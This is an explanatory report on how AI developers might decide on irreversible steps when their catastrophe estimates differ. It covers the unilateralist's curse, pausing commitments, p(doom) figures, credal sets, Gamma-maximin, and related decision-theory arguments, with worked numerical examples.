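# Deferring to the most pessimistic AI developer under imprecise probabilities

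## The decision and the developers' estimates

AI developers disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and several of them could act on their own view. Some of the actions they could take are irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies. A company that starts a training run and ends up with a system outside its control may not get a second try. In this report, a step is an irreversible action of this kind. A developer can either go ahead with a step or hold back, meaning not take it now. The developer's catastrophe estimate is its probability that the step leads to an irreversible catastrophe.

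Gamma-maximin is a decision rule for cases where several probabilities are credible and nobody can tell which is right. A group that follows it calculates each option's expected value under every one of those probabilities, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the simplest case, this becomes a deferral rule, under which the group goes ahead only if its most pessimistic developer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe is below the risk threshold. Above that threshold, going ahead has a lower expected value than holding back. The deferral rule looks prudent when everything could be lost, but it also lets one developer with a bad estimate stop everybody else.

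### When each developer acts alone

Without a rule for the group, the most optimistic developer decides, so one company can publish a release that four others judge too dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named and modelled this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each of N agents wants to act only if the act's true value to everyone, V\*, is positive. None of them knows V\*, and each estimates it with an independent random error whose cumulative distribution function is F. The probability that a given agent mistakes a harmful act for a good one is 1 − F(−V\*), and the probability that at least one of the N does is 1 − F(−V\*)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the act's true value is −1, a lone agent gets it wrong about 16% of the time, but at least one of five agents gets it wrong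 about 58% of the time. This happens even though no agent is selfish and the errors are unbiased, because the highest estimate decides, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done the same and had not. The same arithmetic applies in reverse in a spoiler case, where any one member can block an initiative, and a deferral rule deliberately creates a spoiler case.

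Real developers differ from these agents in two ways. They read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are hardly independent, which weakens the effect. They also stand to profit from going ahead, which strengthens it.

### What the companies have committed to

The nearest existing proposal to a deferral rule is a coordinated pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett put forward in 2023. As *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes after investigation and mitigation, once the models meet defined safety thresholds. One company's result can therefore pause work at the others, but only if that result is a failed test, which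 outsiders can in principle repeat. A developer who thinks a rival's training run is 20% likely to end in disaster cannot use the scheme to pause it while the models pass every test.

Alaga and Schuett propose several versions of coordinated pausing, and Felstead worries that US antitrust law punishes the stronger ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without examining the justification. A formal pausing agreement risks that treatment. A version in which each company contracts separately with a common auditor is easier to defend, and purely voluntary pausing raises little concern because it involves no agreement. Even a court willing to weigh justifications might not accept safety as one. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public,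 the Supreme Court rejected the defence. A pause would need commitment, notification, verification and penalties to work, but these are also evidence of a forbidden agreement. A deferral rule between companies would need most of them too. Felstead's cleanest remedy is a statute requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds, since complying with a law is not a conspiracy. In June 2026 he saw no sign that such a statute was imminent.

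Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has made its willingness to pause depend on what its rivals do, not on how worried they are. Felstead quotes a 2026 essay in which the company expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Companies' promises about their own conduct have a mixed record. According to The Business Times opinion piece *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds at which a model warrants caution, and then moved them as competition grew.

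In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company with employee-like access, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who are to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how well models and training processes are aligned with what their makers intend. He does not list stopping a training run among their powers. OpenAI promised to match the commitment, but in December the blogger thezvi complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier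 Essay* that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Later that September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On December 3, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for board committees to review compliance by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These commitments all concern each company's own models, auditor and board.

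The restraint companies have shown this autumn has also been voluntary. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and it has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their companies' voluntary pauses when they separately called for tighter rules on November 30.

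Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the speed of development. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This commitment, too, depends on the company's own belief. None of these commitments makes one developer's catastrophe estimate binding on another. An arrangement closer to that may be coming, since thezvi, in *AI #196*, wrote in late November that there are "going to be some joint guardrails".

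### What developers and their staff have said about the risk

To defer to the most pessimistic among them, the companies would first have to find out who that is, and public statements are a poor guide. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) collected several figures in September for p(doom), insiders' shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Amodei's is 10 to 25%. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has put his at around 20%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, dismisses any such figure as a wild guess, though he thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

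The most precise statement comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes him as writing in September that AI could kill all humans and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that this is his own view, not an official Anthropic estimate. According to Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, he is worried about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. His estimate is not about the models now on sale.

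Others have been just as pessimistic without giving a number. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience in November that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". This ranks AI above every other single cause of death for those people, but doesn't specify by how much.

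| Person | Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A "catastrophic outcome" | None given | None given | Scribner |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | p(doom), not further defined | None given | None given | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None given; his concern is future superintelligence | Outlook India, Western Standard |
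| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | None | Doom, less likely than nuclear holocaust | None given | None given | Scribner |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | None | Death in an AI accident | Listeners' lifetimes | None given | The Business Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | 30 years | None given | The Business Times |

Hinton runs no AI company and is in the table for comparison. A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Scribner charts, gives a more clearly defined estimate than any in the table, because it specifies an event, a period and a condition. The experts surveyed put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% if business continues on its current path. However, the survey did not ask them about any particular step.

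### From a headline figure to the risk of one step

A company deciding whether to release a model on Tuesday cannot use any of these numbers as they stand, partly because people define "doom" differently. Scribner notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The same person could consistently give 10% for extinction and 25% for the wider set of disasters, so Amodei and Hubinger may disagree less than their figures suggest. Hubinger's figure is also only a lower bound. "Over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, which is too vague for a group that needs to know its highest estimate in order to defer to it.

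The larger difficulty is that a headline figure covers everything that anyone might do over many years. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% over a decade and expects developers to take 40 equally dangerous, independent steps in that time. Each step then carries a risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/40), or about 0.26%, and the researcher might well approve any one of them despite seeming pessimistic. If the researcher instead believes that nearly all the danger comes from one training run, the one that sets off recursive self-improvement, they would estimate the risk at close to 10% for that run and close to zero for the other 39 steps. Hubinger's remarks fit the second case better, since he calls the risk from existing models "low".

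On CNN in September, Amodei gave his own objection to naming a number. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he said a fixed percentage makes the matter sound like "a roll of the dice", when the danger depends on what companies and governments do next. On the right path it is "very low", and on the wrong one it may be "even higher" than the figures people quote. He is right about unconditional figures, but his objection doesn't apply to conditional ones, and is in fact a reason to give them. An example is the probability that this model, released this month with these safeguards, leads to a catastrophe. Numbers like that ought to replace "very low" and "even higher".

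Gold (2026) raises a more serious objection in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, arguing that a probability implies expertise, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Hinton likewise calls his own estimate a gut feeling. The Associated Press, in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), writes that "No one knows" how reasonable the fears are. These doubts apply to a single step as much as to a decade, and they are a good reason to distrust anyone's precise figure. But a developer still has to decide whether to go ahead, and a company that does so acts as if the risk were below some level, even if nobody there wrote the level down. One response is to use a credal set, a set of probability functions that all count as credible, instead of a single figure.

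Developers could most naturally publish estimates for single steps in the system cards and risk reports they release about particular models. Press accounts of Anthropic's latest risk report describe the risk in words, without a number. Western Standard paraphrases the report's finding as "minimal", close to Hubinger's "low". A reader could take "low" to mean 0.1% or 5%, and those can lead to opposite decisions. Amodei's outline for legislation starts with mandatory risk assessments, but thezvi doubts that anyone could specify such a report tightly enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming it. A required percentage would presumably be no harder to game than a written description.

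### The risk threshold and a worked example

How low is low enough depends on the stakes. Let holding back be worth h, a successful step s and a catastrophe c, where s is greater than h and h is greater than c. A developer with catastrophe estimate p expects going ahead to be worth (1 − p)s + pc. This exceeds h exactly when

p < (s − h) / (s − c).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, which is the gain from success divided by the difference in value between success and catastrophe. If holding back is worth 0, success +3 and catastrophe −97, then going ahead is worth 3(1 − p) − 97p = 3 − 100p, so the threshold is 3%.

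The units are arbitrary, but the proportions between the values strongly affect the threshold. If catastrophe is valued at −997, the threshold drops to 0.3%. Two developers who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about whether to take the step if one thinks extinction is ten times worse than the other does.

Setting the value of holding back at zero also assumes that nothing terrible happens if the group waits. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. To include this kind of worry in the formula, let q be the probability of catastrophe when the group holds back. Holding back is then worth −97q, and the threshold becomes 3% + 0.97q. If outsiders create a 5% risk whatever the group does, the threshold rises to 7.85%. A developer can thus argue for going ahead without disputing anybody's estimate of the step's risk. The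 example below keeps q at zero.

Five developers, A to E, are considering the same step. They agree on the values of the three outcomes. Unlike the people quoted above, they are all estimating the probability of the same event over the same period. The numbers are invented.

| Developer | Catastrophe estimate | Expected value of going ahead | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | +2.9 | Go ahead |
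| B | 0.5% | +2.5 | Go ahead |
| C | 1% | +2 | Go ahead |
| D | 2% | +1 | Go ahead |
| E | 20% | −17 | Hold back |

If each developer acts alone, the step happens, because A, B, C and D can each take it without anyone's permission. A group that uses the median estimate, 1%, also goes ahead, with an expected gain of 2. If the group uses the mean, 4.72%, the expected value of going ahead is −1.72 and it holds back, although E accounts for 4 of those 4.72 percentage points and the other four estimates average 0.9%. The deferral rule uses the maximum, E's 20%, which gives an expected value of −17. The group therefore holds back, and would do so even if A to D cut their estimates to zero.

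## The estimates as a set of credible probabilities

The median, the mean and the maximum each reduce five estimates to one number before anyone makes a decision. A credal set keeps all five as probability functions, each of which gives a probability to every event in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one probability function. The committee holds only the opinions that all its members share.

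An event's lower probability is its lowest probability under any member of the set, and its upper probability is the highest. For the five developers' step, catastrophe has a lower probability of 0.1% and an upper probability of 20%. An event's upper probability equals one minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, so the lower probability of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. Expected values also become ranges, and the expected value of going ahead runs from −17 to +2.9.

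Unlike a single probability, a credal set can distinguish an estimate based on evidence from a guess. Two people may both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%, one because she has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and the other because he knows nothing about it. Her credal set contains only 50%, while his contains every probability from 0 to 100%.

However, the range doesn't capture everything in the set. Suppose each of the five developers thinks a second step is twice as dangerous as the first. The two ranges are then 0.1–20% and 0.2–40%. Because they overlap, a reader who saw only the ranges couldn't tell which step was safer, even though all five developers agree that the first is.

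### Numbers that resemble a credal set

Instead of keeping a set, a group could give each developer a probability of being right, which produces a probability distribution over probabilities. If the group then averages the estimates using these weights, it gets a single number. Equal weights give 4.72%. If E gets a weight of 5% and the other four share the rest equally, the result is about 1.9%, below the 3% risk threshold. If E gets 15%, the result is about 3.8%, and the group holds back. A group that uses a credal set declines to choose between these weights, on the grounds that it has no evidence for either.

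If the evidence is too thin to fix a single probability, how can it fix a set with exact boundaries? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's pragmatic answer is to make a model of belief only as complicated as the problem requires. This is reasonable in general, but less reassuring when a decision depends entirely on where one boundary lies.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two other measures, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it from 1. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because you know of only two blanks. The gap of 3/6 is your ignorance about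 the hidden faces. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

For the die, Belief and Plausibility match the bounds of a credal set. The hidden faces could have zero to three stars, so the probability of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. The match can fail when experts conflict. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts assign 15% and 20% to a catastrophe and the rest to safety. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine independent evidence, multiplies these weights. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. The rule discards the 0.29 and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%, lower than either expert's figure. If the experts are instead ignorant about the remainder, Belief is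 32% and Plausibility is 100%. A credal set made from the same two figures, read as probabilities, would run from 15% to 20%.

Lohn admits that having several combination rules with such different results is an important shortcoming. Dempster's rule also assumes that each expert brings new evidence, but developers read the same papers, so the rule can count the same evidence twice. For experts who share evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. A credal set avoids the double counting, since a second developer who repeats C's 1% doesn't change the set.

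But Lohn's measures include how much evidence is behind each estimate, which a set of bare estimates leaves out. He calculates an expert's probability as the evidence for an event divided by the total evidence for and against it. On that formula, E's 20% could come from 0.2 for catastrophe and 0.8 against, with no ignorance at all. It could also come from 0.001 for and 0.004 against, with the other 0.995 being ignorance, in which case E has almost no evidence either way. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, and a group of developers would do well to ask E.

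### Elkin's union of expert opinions

The case for keeping every estimate comes from a dispute about the precautionary principle, which the philosopher Martin Peterson thinks should guide what decision-makers believe, not how they act. His version includes an ecumenical principle, which requires them to consider all expert views, not just those of the most prominent experts. For outright beliefs, this means that a decision-maker must believe a claim if every expert believes it, may believe it if at least some do, and must not believe it if none do. He avoids combining the experts' probabilities because the result would look more precise than the evidence justifies.

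Lee Elkin, another philosopher, replies that this worry applies to averages, not to probabilities in general. In his example, two equally reliable medical experts assess whether a treatment reduces symptoms. One gives it a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.9, for an average of 0.6. Two experts who both said 0.6 would produce the same average, so a health minister who sees only that figure can't tell agreement from a sharp dispute. The average also suggests that the evidence favours the treatment, although one of the experts thinks it probably doesn't work. Under Elkin's union principle, the minister should adopt all of the experts' opinions and no others. The minister's credal set then contains both 0.3 and 0.9 as probabilities that the treatment works.

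Elkin also finds a contradiction in Peterson's rules. One rule lets a decision-maker believe whatever some experts believe, so they may side with the famous experts and ignore the rest, which the ecumenical principle forbids. In the case of the five developers, that rule would let the group adopt A's view that the step is safe and ignore E, but the union principle rules this out.

But the set also discards information. Nine experts at 0.3 and one at 0.9 produce the same set as one of each, and most people would consider how many experts gave each estimate relevant unless the nine had copied from one another. Elkin objects to the average because it conceals the spread, but the minister could see the spread next to the average and still decide by the average. So the argument gives the group a good reason not to hide E's estimate, but it doesn't show that E's estimate should affect the decision.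 Elkin leaves the choice of a decision rule open, though he mentions Gamma-maximin as a precautionary one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stewart and Ojea Quintana defended imprecise pooling on more formal grounds in 2018, arguing that it has attractive properties that no method ending in a single probability function has. The encyclopedia also reports an older result that when a group's members disagree about both probabilities and values, no single compromise, other than one member's own view, is guaranteed to respect every preference they all share. This result doesn't apply to the five developers because they agree about values, but real developers may well disagree about them.

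### The probabilities in between

The minister's set could contain only 0.3 and 0.9, or it could also contain every value in between. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who did much to develop the theory of credal sets, argued that a set should include every mixture, or weighted average, of the probability functions in it. This has some appeal, because it would be odd to call both 2% and 20% credible for the developers' step while ruling out 10%.

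However, mixtures can contradict something all the members agree on. In an example from the encyclopedia, one member gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both consider the events independent. The equal mixture gives each event 1/2, but it gives the two together 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. Someone unsure which member is right might accept this, since the first event happening would be evidence for the member who thought both events likely. But the mixture is wrong as a statement of what the members jointly believe.

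Gamma-maximin gives the same answer for the step whether or not the group adds the mixtures, because an option's expected value under a mixture is an average of its expected values under the members, and an average is never lower than the lowest number in it. The mixtures can matter if the group asks which options are E-admissible, meaning best under at least one probability function in the set. Suppose the developers could also make a limited release that carries a fifth of the risk and is worth 1 if it succeeds. For a developer with catastrophe estimate p, the limited release has an expected value of 1 − 19.6p, compared with 3 − 100p for going ahead and 0 for holding back. It is best when p lies between about 2.5% and 5.1%. None of the five estimates falls in that range, so no developer ranks this compromise first, and it is E-admissible only if the group adds the mixtures.

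### Who belongs in the set

Elkin's principle includes every expert but doesn't specify who counts as one. This matters under the deferral rule because including one more person can reverse the decision.

At a minimum, a group could require its members' estimates to be sincere. A developer who says 20% to hold up a rival shouldn't count, but the others can't check. Even honest forecasters have reasons to shade their figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe several in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Under one common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to report the high end of one's range. A high p(doom) can also signal commitment to the AI safety community. Developers with a product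 to sell have an incentive to report a low one.

The group could test for expertise instead, but expertise is hard to measure for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the other would get the better score, an evaluator would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The group therefore can't use track records to decide whether to trust A's 0.1% over C's 1%. Far fewer forecasts would be enough to identify a forecaster who never went below 20%, but those forecasts would be on ordinary questions, and skill at those may not carry over to AI catastrophes.

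A group could instead admit any estimate that is consistent with the evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes the philosopher James Joyce's version of this idea, which includes every probability function "that the evidence does not exclude". The evidence excludes very few probabilities for an unprecedented event, so the set would include an estimate of 60% as well as E's 20%, even if no developer believed it. A group that deferred to the most pessimistic function in such a set would never take a risky step. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a stricter version, in which each function has a reliability rating and only sufficiently reliable ones count, though somebody still has to assign the ratings.

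The most workable requirement is probably that developers give reasons for an estimate before it counts. They would have to describe the catastrophe, the period, how this step would lead to the catastrophe, and what evidence would lower the estimate. The other developers can check that the reasons exist and concern the step in question without having to find them convincing. If they had to be convinced, E could never stop a step that the others favoured.

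This would exclude numbers given without reasons, but not a well-argued mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over several months in late 2022. They found mostly speculation that anyone could come up with, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster.

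### What five developers might miss

Even if the group includes every credible developer, its set of estimates can still be too narrow. The five developers all chose to build advanced AI. People who think a step like this has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe mostly don't start AI companies, and those who join one may leave. The rule would therefore defer to the most pessimistic person still willing to work in the industry, who may be much more optimistic than the most pessimistic credible person outside it.

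Selection can push estimates up as well. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful will find it easier to imagine a disaster. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 0.38%. These figures are four years old and aren't about any particular step, but the gap suggests that a group of only developers needs outsiders, some of whom will be less worried than the developers.

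### Whether disagreement calls for a set

All of this assumes that when experts disagree, a group should keep the disagreement, but the spread may be only noise. If five people measure a table and get five lengths, the table still has one length, and they estimate it by taking the average. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical error of the average is smaller than that of a single measurement by a factor of the square root of five. Bostrom and colleagues' model of agents acting alone has errors of this kind.

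Catastrophe estimates differ from table lengths in two ways. First, it isn't obvious which average to take. With the arithmetic mean, the group holds back. Equal-weight logarithmic pooling, which averages the log odds, gives about 1.2%, so the group goes ahead. Both methods treat the five developers equally, but the first in effect assumes that errors add to an estimate and the second that they multiply it. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to test which assumption is closer to the truth.

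Second, the errors are unlikely to be independent, and some of the disagreement doesn't look like error. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, despite months of argument and financial rewards for persuading one another. A follow-up study traced many of their disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview that went beyond AI. If D thinks advanced AI will behave like earlier software and E thinks it will behave like a rival species, an average of their estimates reflects neither view.

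Even so, the reason to use a set is that the evidence is too thin to determine how much weight each view deserves, not that the developers disagree. If E's 20% came from a misplaced decimal point, the right response would be to correct it. And five developers could all say 1% on almost no evidence, in which case their agreement would make the probability look far better known than it is. Persistent disagreement between informed people suggests that the evidence is too thin to weigh their views, but doesn't prove it.

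### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise probabilities, however little evidence they have. In his example, your probability for a claim H ranges from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You learn nothing about H between the bets, and you care only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga says it can't be rational to refuse both.

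A person with a single probability never refuses both bets. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions. But if your probabilities for H range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A ranges from +$12.50 down to −$5, so it seems natural to say that you may take it or leave it. The same goes for Bet B, so you may end up refusing both.

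Elga considers several solutions and rejects them all. One is to bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then you would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is the precision you wanted to avoid. Another is to adopt a rule against refusing both bets in sequence. Refusing Bet B would then be irrational if you had already refused Bet A but fine if nobody had offered you Bet A, although the money at stake in Bet B is the same either way.

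The best-known reply is that some rules for imprecise probabilities do give the right answer about the bets, provided the person looks ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, considers someone who follows Gamma-maximin, which judges each option by its lowest expected value. If she has taken Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because taking it guarantees her $5 overall and refusing it has a lowest expected value of −$5. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too, because taking it has a lowest expected value of −$7.50 and refusing it leaves her with nothing. She can work this out before the first bet, so she is choosing between both bets and neither, and she takes both.

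Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that Gamma-maximin avoids his argument, but objected that the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proved that the rule avoids the argument for any range of probabilities, as long as the person knows her own probabilities, expects to stay rational and will remember her first choice. A rule that permits any E-admissible option doesn't avoid the argument, because it leaves open whether she will take the second bet.

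Some philosophers defend even the more permissive rules. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the lack of a good decision rule wouldn't make imprecise probabilities a bad description of belief. Being unable to compare two goods also causes trouble in sequences of choices, but few people would conclude that all goods must be comparable.

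Mahtani thinks Elga's argument survives the first reply. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities have unstable betting behaviour, so they can't rely on predictions of what they will do about the second bet. This is a serious problem for an individual who hasn't written down her rule, but less serious for companies that have written down their rule and their estimates, because anyone can calculate what they will do next. The prediction could still fail if a member left or revised an estimate between two decisions. So Elga's argument gives developers a reason to consider connected steps together, but not to replace their five estimates with one.

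### Whether such estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor take Gold's objection further. Where there are no similar past events to count, a forecaster might derive a probability from a trusted model. That works reasonably well for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, but no comparable model exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They doubt that combining many judgements helps, since the forecasters may share biases.

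A credal set doesn't answer this objection. It shows more accurately than an average how little anyone knows, but it consists of the same unreliable estimates. A rule that uses only the most pessimistic one therefore depends heavily on a single unreliable number. A group that used the median could still decide well if one estimate were bad.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy, however, and allow that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. Their main concern is legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Five companies could voluntarily agree to defer to the most worried among them without violating that principle, but a law requiring them to do so might violate it, because it would restrict four of them on the basis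 of an estimate they had reasonably rejected.

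## Gamma-maximin and when it lets the most pessimistic developer decide

Elkin's union principle settles which probabilities a group should keep, but not what it should do with them. Gamma-maximin is one answer. Let M be the group's credal set, and let E_p(d) be the expected value of an option d under a probability function p in M. The group chooses the option d that maximises

min E_p(d), taken over every p in M.

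Two options can have their lowest expected values under different probability functions in the set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares this to a game against nature, in which nature picks the probability function that leaves you worst off.

Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, traces the name "Gamma-maximin" to robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of their assumptions are wrong. Statisticians often write the set of probability functions as Γ (capital gamma). Economists call the rule maxmin expected utility.

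Troffaes assumes that the probability of each state of the world doesn't depend on which option you choose, but the probability of a catastrophe does depend on whether a developer releases a model. The solution is to define the states by what each option would lead to. "Releasing this model would cause a catastrophe" is true or false whatever the group does, and E gives it a probability of 20%. With three options there are eight such states, because each option either would or wouldn't end in catastrophe.

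### The worst expected value and the worst outcome

Gamma-maximin is easy to confuse with maximin, an older rule that ignores probabilities and compares only each option's worst outcome. For the five developers' step, the worst outcome of going ahead is a catastrophe, worth −97, and holding back is worth 0. A group following maximin therefore holds back even if all five put the risk at one in a billion. Under Gamma-maximin it would go ahead, because the lowest expected value of doing so would be almost +3.

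Maximin becomes useless if holding back could also end in catastrophe. Both options then have the same worst outcome, so the rule treats a 0.1% risk and a 90% risk as equally bad.

Gamma-maximin becomes maximin when the credal set contains every possible probability function, and ordinary expected-value maximisation when it contains only one (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018, *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*). A group that admitted every estimate the evidence doesn't exclude would therefore end up close to maximin.

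### Ellsberg's urns

The usual motivation for looking at the worst expected value is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986) begins with a version of it. There are two urns, each with 100 balls. The known urn has 50 black and 50 red. The unknown urn also has only black and red balls, but you don't know how many of each. You pick an urn and a colour, and win $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the known urn.

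No single probability function can explain this. If you would rather bet on black from the known urn than on black from the unknown one, your probability of black from the unknown urn must be below 50%. By the same reasoning, your probability of red from the unknown urn must also be below 50%, but the two have to add up to 100%.

Gamma-maximin explains the preference for betting on the known urn. Suppose, as in an example of Hill's, that your probabilities of black from the unknown urn run from 30% to 70%. The lowest expected winnings from a bet on either colour from that urn are then $30, while a bet on either colour from the known urn has expected winnings of $50.

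People aren't always this cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than researchers usually assume. It also reports that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain the pattern differently. They think people treat the bet like a real-life offer from a stranger, who they suspect has an advantage. According to Hill, when the balls come in ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer the unknown urn, which is the opposite of what Gamma-maximin recommends. The urn examples make it plausible that avoiding unknown odds can be reasonable, but they don't show that it is required.

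### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler published a theorem about which preferences between options fit Gamma-maximin. Most of its axioms are standard. A person can compare any two options, and her preferences are transitive. Small enough changes in the chances don't reverse a strict preference. If one option gives a result at least as good as another's in every state, she likes it at least as much. She isn't indifferent between all options.

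The two distinctive axioms, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, concern mixtures. A half-and-half mixture of two bets gives you, in every state, a 50% chance of what each bet would pay in that state. Mixing a bet on black from the unknown urn with a bet on red from it is an example of what economists call hedging. It gives you a 50% chance of $100 whichever colour comes out, so the unknown proportion no longer matters.

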